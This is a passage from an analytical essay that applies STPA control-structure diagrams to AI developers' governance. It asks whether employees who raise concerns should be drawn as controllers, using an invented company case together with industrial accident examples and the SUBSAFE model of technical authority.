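| Staff stay, or withdraw a threat, when only the fear of losing them would work | Found as an action that is missing or stops too soon | Vanishes |
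| The executives' account contradicts the staff's | Not among the staff's actions | New |
| The board gets so many reports that it overlooks the important one | Not among the staff's actions | New |
| The board lifts a delay before the filter passes | Not among the staff's actions | New |

In this drawing, where the employees' arrow ends at the board, eight of the 13 entries in the table of unsafe actions remain. They include the mistaken letter and all the cases that Leveson and Thomas mention, in which information is missing or late. The other five drop out because their effects do not depend on informing the board. When filter engineers resign, the filters lose their operators whether or not any director hears about it. Evasion instructions in a public letter reach attackers directly. A threat to resign may prompt executives to act when they already know that the filter is weak and more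 information would not change their minds.

The analyst could recover some of these findings, because STPA also looks for disturbances to the controlled process, and the loss of six engineers is one. But an analyst working from the feedback drawing has no particular reason to think of it, since staff appear there only as a source of information. An analyst who misses it would also miss the requirement to train more than nine people to run the filters, which neither loss scenario produces.

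The new findings are about the board. In the late-report scenario, the executives might tell the directors that W-5 has passed its tests in the same week that the engineer tells them the biology filter blocks only 85% of harmful requests. Both accounts could be honest, because the executives may be thinking of the cyber filter. The board therefore needs a rule for such conflicts, such as requiring a test result for each filter on the new model before it accepts either account. An analyst who started with staff as a controller would also find the need for this rule, but only after analyzing the board's own control actions.

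The choice of drawing also changes the requirements. Both drawings produce requirements for a route past line management and a recipient with the power to delay, although in the feedback drawing that recipient may simply be the board. The reply deadline and preserved access are easier to miss in the feedback drawing, because the analyst has to ask only whether the staff's information is correct, rather than what they know and how they find out. Leveson and Thomas do tell analysts to explain why a sensor might give a wrong reading, so a careful analyst could still discover that Wrenfield had closed the results page.

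Wrenfield is a single invented case, and anyone who analyses both drawings will carry ideas from one to the other. It would be fairer to give each drawing to a separate team and compare their lists, ideally using a real developer's records. Even then, some differences between the lists would come from the teams' judgement.

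## Whether employees belong on AI governance diagrams

Drawing Wrenfield's staff as a controller helped the analyst find hazards that drawing them as an arrow to the board did not reveal. This is a reason to include employees only if their box does not mislead the people who use the diagram. Those people use it for different purposes, such as designing a company's safeguards, investigating an accident, auditing a developer or arguing that a model is safe.

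### What a diagram loses without employees

Employees have influenced AI developers' decisions. A diagram of OpenAI that included only directors, executives and investors would not adequately explain why the board took Sam Altman back in November 2023. An analyst who prefers a simpler diagram could answer that it need not include everything that affects the outcome. Leveson and Thomas, for example, place bad weather outside the boundary of an aircraft system and treat it as a condition that designers must cope with. The analyst could treat a staff revolt the same way.

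The comparison between employees and weather is weak, because weather has no goals and does not react to what the pilot does. Employees have goals, react to what the company does, and work inside the system. The company hires them, decides what they may see, and can change how it responds to them, so its designers have choices about employees that they do not have about the weather.

Drawing employees also helps an analyst notice missing replies and protections. The model of an AI developer that listed "reporting employees" as a controller revealed that public documents describe no reply to them. The same team's STPA diagram had no box for these employees, so it could not show the gap. A lawyer with a list of the duties in California's SB 53 would also have found the gap for employees the law covers, but that list would leave out an engineer who reports a lawful but dangerous plan and needs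 a reply just as much.

The third reason applies to models that a company uses internally, for example to write its own code, before selling them. Customers cannot notice faults in a model they do not have, and a regulator may know only what the company tells it. Staff who work with the model every day may be the only people who can tell outsiders how it behaves. But this is a stronger reason to draw an arrow from staff to the regulator than to treat staff as a controller. External evaluators with proper access could also monitor the model more systematically than staff can, without risking their jobs.

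Better information may not be enough either. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the Texas City oil refinery, where an explosion followed years of neglected maintenance. Every assessment of the refinery's culture found that it discouraged staff from reporting safety problems upward. Yet the company's own audits had identified serious risks, and managers had not intervened. More reports from staff would have added to warnings that managers were already ignoring. A diagram that includes employees should therefore also show who has to act on what they report.

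### What a box can wrongly suggest

Arrows on a control diagram stand for designed channels. AI developers don't design mass resignations or give ordinary staff the duty to stop a bad release. Leveson requires a control structure to distribute responsibility for safety appropriately. If a diagram shows ordinary staff, who have no such responsibility, beside groups that do, readers may not notice that the company has left a duty unassigned.

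STAMP analysts do, however, draw structures that differ from the design. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) includes two diagrams for Walkerton, a Canadian town where contaminated water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. One shows the controls as Ontario designed them, and the other shows them at the time of the accident. By then the government had closed its water-testing laboratory, and the private laboratories that replaced it had no duty to report contamination to the ministries.

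The Walkerton case supports drawing the channels that actually exist, although the main change there was the loss of an official channel, not the growth of an unofficial one. The objection also applies to only some of what employees do. California's legislature designed the reporting channel in SB 53, so an arrow for it is as official as any other on the diagram. Open letters, resignations and leaks have no such basis.

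Giving employees a box on the diagram may also lead people to rely on a safeguard that does not work. In Leveson's account of the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, managers seem to have relied on operators to notice anything strange while restarting a reactor and to stop the process. But the operators had no training in starting up the plant. They expected alarms and pressure swings, and they could not see how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly and added heat. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it trusted its researchers to object to a dangerous release while keeping the test results from them.

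STPA partly protects against this because the analyst must list a missing action as unsafe even when a backup exists. That helps people who read the whole analysis, but a director who sees only the diagram may count five controllers and feel reassured. An auditor can set off an alarm to test it but has no similar way to test whether 50 engineers would resign, so the director's impression is hard to correct.

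Critics can also object that employee action is rare, slow and sometimes harmful. Rarity is the weakest objection, because boards seldom dismiss a chief executive and still appear on the diagram. Slowness is a reason to include employees, since an analyst can find the delay only by putting them on the diagram and timing their response. Harm is a stronger objection, because the OpenAI staff who demanded Altman's return did not know whether the board had a safety reason for dismissing him. An analyst can address this by naming a goal in the box, such as "staff who want the tests finished before release". That group is a possible controller, while staff in general might push in any direction.

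If employees belong on the diagram, investors, journalists and customers might too. Leveson and Thomas do not give a fixed list, and they write that courts, insurers and user groups may be important enough to include. But an analyst can limit the number of boxes by including only parties that meet Ashby's conditions and whose action could lead to a hazard if it were missing or badly timed. These tests exclude an investor who wants an earlier release, but an insurer that refuses cover until the tests are complete may pass. A journalist usually passes on what someone else has found, so the diagram can show journalists as an arrow instead of a box.

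Employees also differ from all these parties because they run the safeguards, which may stop working if they leave. An analyst who does not classify employees as a controller still has to record that the safeguards depend on them.

### Power, and who draws the diagram

Managers who see employees drawn as a safety control on a diagram may start to manage them as one. They might order everyone to report concerns, then punish those who had stayed silent before a bad release. An analysis of the space shuttle accidents made a similar proposal, recommending sanctions, up to the loss of a licence, for engineers who breach a duty to prevent harm. Dekker and Nyce (2013), in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, object that such remedies make individuals responsible and ignore the institutions that limit what those individuals can do.

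Dekker and Nyce argue more broadly that safety researchers have mostly neglected power and so describe organisations as more harmonious than they are. Some hospitals, for example, train junior staff to question senior surgeons. Dekker and Nyce point out that this doesn't change who has authority, because a trainee surgeon still needs a letter of recommendation from the person they are supposed to question. Similarly, an AI developer can invite researchers to speak up while the manager whose launch they criticise decides on their promotion.

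Dekker and Nyce are also wary of "just culture" schemes, in which managers use set rules to decide whether an employee made an honest mistake or behaved recklessly. They see these schemes partly as a way for managers to regain control over staff, after people had increasingly blamed the system and its managers for failures. In research they cite, physicians rated their hospitals' treatment of staff as the most fair, and nurses rated it as the least fair. A company that sorted whistleblowers into responsible and irresponsible could produce a similar divide in how fair its staff think it is.

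Staff also have power over their superiors that is hard to show on a diagram. Nurses may choose how urgently to describe a patient's symptoms, or threaten to report a doctor through the hospital's incident system. A diagram would have an arrow from the nurse to whoever reads the incident reports, but the threat influences the doctor, and it works best if the nurse never files a report. An employee's threat to resign works the same way, so the number of recorded reports or resignations is a poor measure of staff influence.

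Leaving employees off the diagram would mainly give auditors the harmonious picture that Dekker and Nyce complain about. It would not protect employees from their managers. Google closed many internal mailing lists after the Project Maven protest without needing a control diagram. However, a detailed drawing can do harm. The dashed lines that explain the *Columbia* imagery requests show who went around the official chain. In a working company, an angry manager could use the same drawing to decide whom to move to another project. Analysts who study a live organisation should therefore draw groups and channels, and keep the names in their interview notes.

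*Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) defends the systems approach partly on grounds that Dekker and Nyce might accept. Leveson argues that efforts to make healthcare safer have focused on physicians and nurses, who have limited control over how a hospital runs. According to a US government report she cites, significant improvements came from redesigning the wider system, for example by changing payments and incentives and sharing information better. On this view, if a developer's safety depends on brave researchers, its structure is badly designed and praising them will not fix it.

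The disagreement is about what a control structure is. For Leveson, it is something engineers can design well or badly, and risk depends on how much power the controls have to enforce the safety constraints. Dekker and Nyce are concerned with power between people, including the power to decide whose behaviour was reasonable. Leveson acknowledges conflict, listing production pressure and managers who do not welcome bad news among the causes of accidents, but an arrow in a control diagram looks the same whether the recipient fears the sender or can dismiss the sender. Dekker and Nyce propose a research agenda rather than a technique, and they do not examine STAMP. Their paper is most useful as a source of questions to write beside each arrow, such as who can punish the sender and who decides whether the report was justified.

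There is little evidence on how well control diagrams work for companies. The most scientific comparison that Leveson cites took place at a fertiliser plant, where experienced teams used STPA and HAZOP, an older method that looks for deviations from intended operating conditions. The HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement for a valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Nobody has run a test like this on a diagram that includes dissenting staff. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that the application of system safety engineering to frontier AI is still limited. The review leaves out reporting and monitoring to keep its scope manageable.

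### When the label makes a difference

Leveson and Thomas's claim that confusing control with feedback rarely matters depends on the fourth step of STPA catching whatever the third step misses. That works for an engineer's report of a failed test, which can be absent, late or wrong whether it is labeled control or feedback. But the claim assumes that the message passes between the same two boxes under either label, and that it matters only because of the information it gives the recipient.

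Other employee actions do not fit these assumptions. A refusal to work stops a launch, and a threat to resign discourages one, even if neither gives the executives new information about the model. The disappearance of the five unsafe actions in the worked comparison did not depend on informing anyone either.

The fourth step might still identify a refusal to work, as an outside disturbance or as a conflicting command from another controller. But the prompt about other controllers helps only if the diagram already shows employees as a controller. Threats are even harder to identify, because Leveson and Thomas explain a human controller's bad decisions mainly through wrong beliefs and flawed decision rules. A chief executive may know that a filter is weak and release the model anyway.

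Drawing staff as a controller when they only supply information is the less serious mistake, because a complete analysis will still reach the board's own control actions. It adds work and some entries that turn out not to matter. An analyst who is unsure should therefore draw a separate box for staff whose action could change the process or the consequences of a decision. An arrow is enough for staff who can only inform.

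Leveson and Thomas discuss wrong labels on a diagram but not missing boxes. Even if the diagram omits employees, the fourth step may reveal that the board lacks an independent source of test results, because the analyst has to consider whether necessary feedback exists. The analyst might then recommend a reporting channel. But nothing would lead the analyst to discover that staff had already tried to warn the board, or that the company had punished them for it.

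### What the diagram is for

To credit a safeguard is to count on it when deciding that a hazard is under control. Whether an analyst may credit employees depends on the purpose of the analysis. The statements in this table are invented:

| Purpose | A statement the analysis could support | A statement that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a structure | "Any engineer can send a failed test straight to the person who can postpone the release." | "If the executives ignore a failed test, staff will object." |
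| Explaining a past event | "The company dropped the launch two days after 300 employees threatened to leave." | "Staff can stop a dangerous launch." |
| Auditing a developer | "Seventeen of the 20 reports we sampled received an answer within five working days." | "Employees feel free to speak up." |
| Arguing a safety case | "The named recipient postponed a practice release in both of this year's tests." | "Our researchers would never let us release a dangerous model." |

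Designers can draw the channels they intend to build, including protected ones for staff, but they should not count on anyone using them. The rules for approving a release should work even when no employee notices a problem or dares to object. Leveson and Thomas recommend hedging actions, which prepare for the failure of an assumption. A developer can treat staff objections as a hedge, provided that it does not weaken any other safeguard because of them.

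*Investigators* should include every influence that the evidence supports, whether or not anybody designed it. An influence need not be reliable to be included, because it has already had its effect, but its reliability matters when somebody draws lessons from the event. If a protest stopped a bad release, the official controls had failed, and the staff who organised the protest may have left before the next bad release. Leveson warns that a period without losses tends to make people overconfident even though the risk has not changed.

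Investigators also need to hear from more than one side. Dekker and Nyce describe two crashes of Boeing 737s in which the manufacturer's representatives blamed the pilots for pressing the wrong rudder pedal. The rudder's control units turned out to need an expensive repair, and crashes of this kind stopped after it. When a release is delayed, management's account alone may leave out the employees, while the protesters' account alone may leave out a safety team that had already recommended the delay.

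*Auditors* can go further than designers because they can collect evidence about a particular company's staff. They can sample old reports, check how long replies took, follow the careers of the people who made the reports, and ask staff what they would do with a worrying result. The Texas City assessments show that outsiders can find out whether a company discourages reports. An auditor may give credit for a reporting channel that has worked repeatedly, but not for a threat that nobody has had to carry out.

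*Safety cases* need the strictest rule. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company that wants to release the system usually writes it, so it has a reason to find the argument convincing. Leveson cites the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. According to the accident report, the people responsible for assurance had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe when they should have looked for ways it might be unsafe.

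SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, certifies a submarine only on objective quality evidence, meaning statements of fact that someone can verify by observation, measurement or testing. A prediction that staff would resist a bad decision cannot meet that standard, so a safety case should give informal action no credit. It should still mention employees where facts about them weaken the argument that the release is safe. An unanswered objection from the team that tested the model is evidence that the release may be unsafe, and so is a filter that only nine people know how to run.

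### Giving the influence formal authority

A developer that wants to count on its staff can give some of them authority. The best-known example of how to do so is SUBSAFE, whose structure Leveson and Thomas describe as a three-legged stool. The legs are the programme manager, the Independent Technical Authority and an organisation that checks compliance. The manager can choose only from options the Authority finds acceptable, and the compliance organisation has as much authority as the other two. Leveson and Thomas credit SUBSAFE with eliminating the accidents it covers for more than 50 years.

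At an AI developer, such an authority would decide which combinations of model, safeguards and customers were technically acceptable, and the executives would choose among them. An engineer with a bad test result would take it to people who had a duty to examine it and the power to remove an option. This arrangement answers the complaint that nobody has assigned staff any responsibility, because the authority's members would have responsibility, power and a duty to account for their decisions. It would also produce records, so an auditor could check how often the authority had refused an option and whether the executives had respected the refusal, and a safety case could cite the result.

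The Navy's version would be hard to copy. SUBSAFE has two definite goals, keeping the hull watertight and ensuring that the crew can control and recover from flooding, and engineers can test both. Frontier AI risk management lacks a stable scientific consensus, which Ziosi and colleagues name as a basic difficulty, so a technical authority at a developer would often have to rely on its members' judgement, which executives can dispute. A developer that delays a model could also lose customers to a rival, a pressure the Navy does not face when it keeps a submarine in port. NASA's technical authority lost its independence even without competitors.

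A smaller step would be to give ordinary staff the power to stop something but not start it. On US aircraft carriers, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Dulac and colleagues are sceptical of researchers who treat this as a general lesson in safety. They say it works on a carrier because there is no time to go up the chain of command, the conditions for aborting are fairly simple, and the sailor can abort a landing but not approve one. A developer could similarly let any member of its testing team pause a release for two days after a failed test, and leave approval to someone else.

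Releases are more complicated than landings, because if the new version repairs a weak filter, pausing it keeps the weak filter in use for two more days. Dulac and colleagues also warn that local decisions can combine badly, as they did before the Zeebrugge ferry accident, when the people who planned the ship, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable did not know how their choices affected one another. Whoever pauses a release should therefore have to immediately tell the teams that depend on it, and the rules should let urgent repairs go ahead.

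Employees without formal authority still need protection when a few of their colleagues have it. Once a company has a technical authority, its managers may tell everyone else to leave safety to the specialists, who may be wrong or under pressure. An engineer who thinks the authority has given in to the executives needs a way to reach the board or a regulator. Employees outside the authority may also be the first to notice it weakening, so the diagram should keep an arrow for their reports that bypasses the authority.
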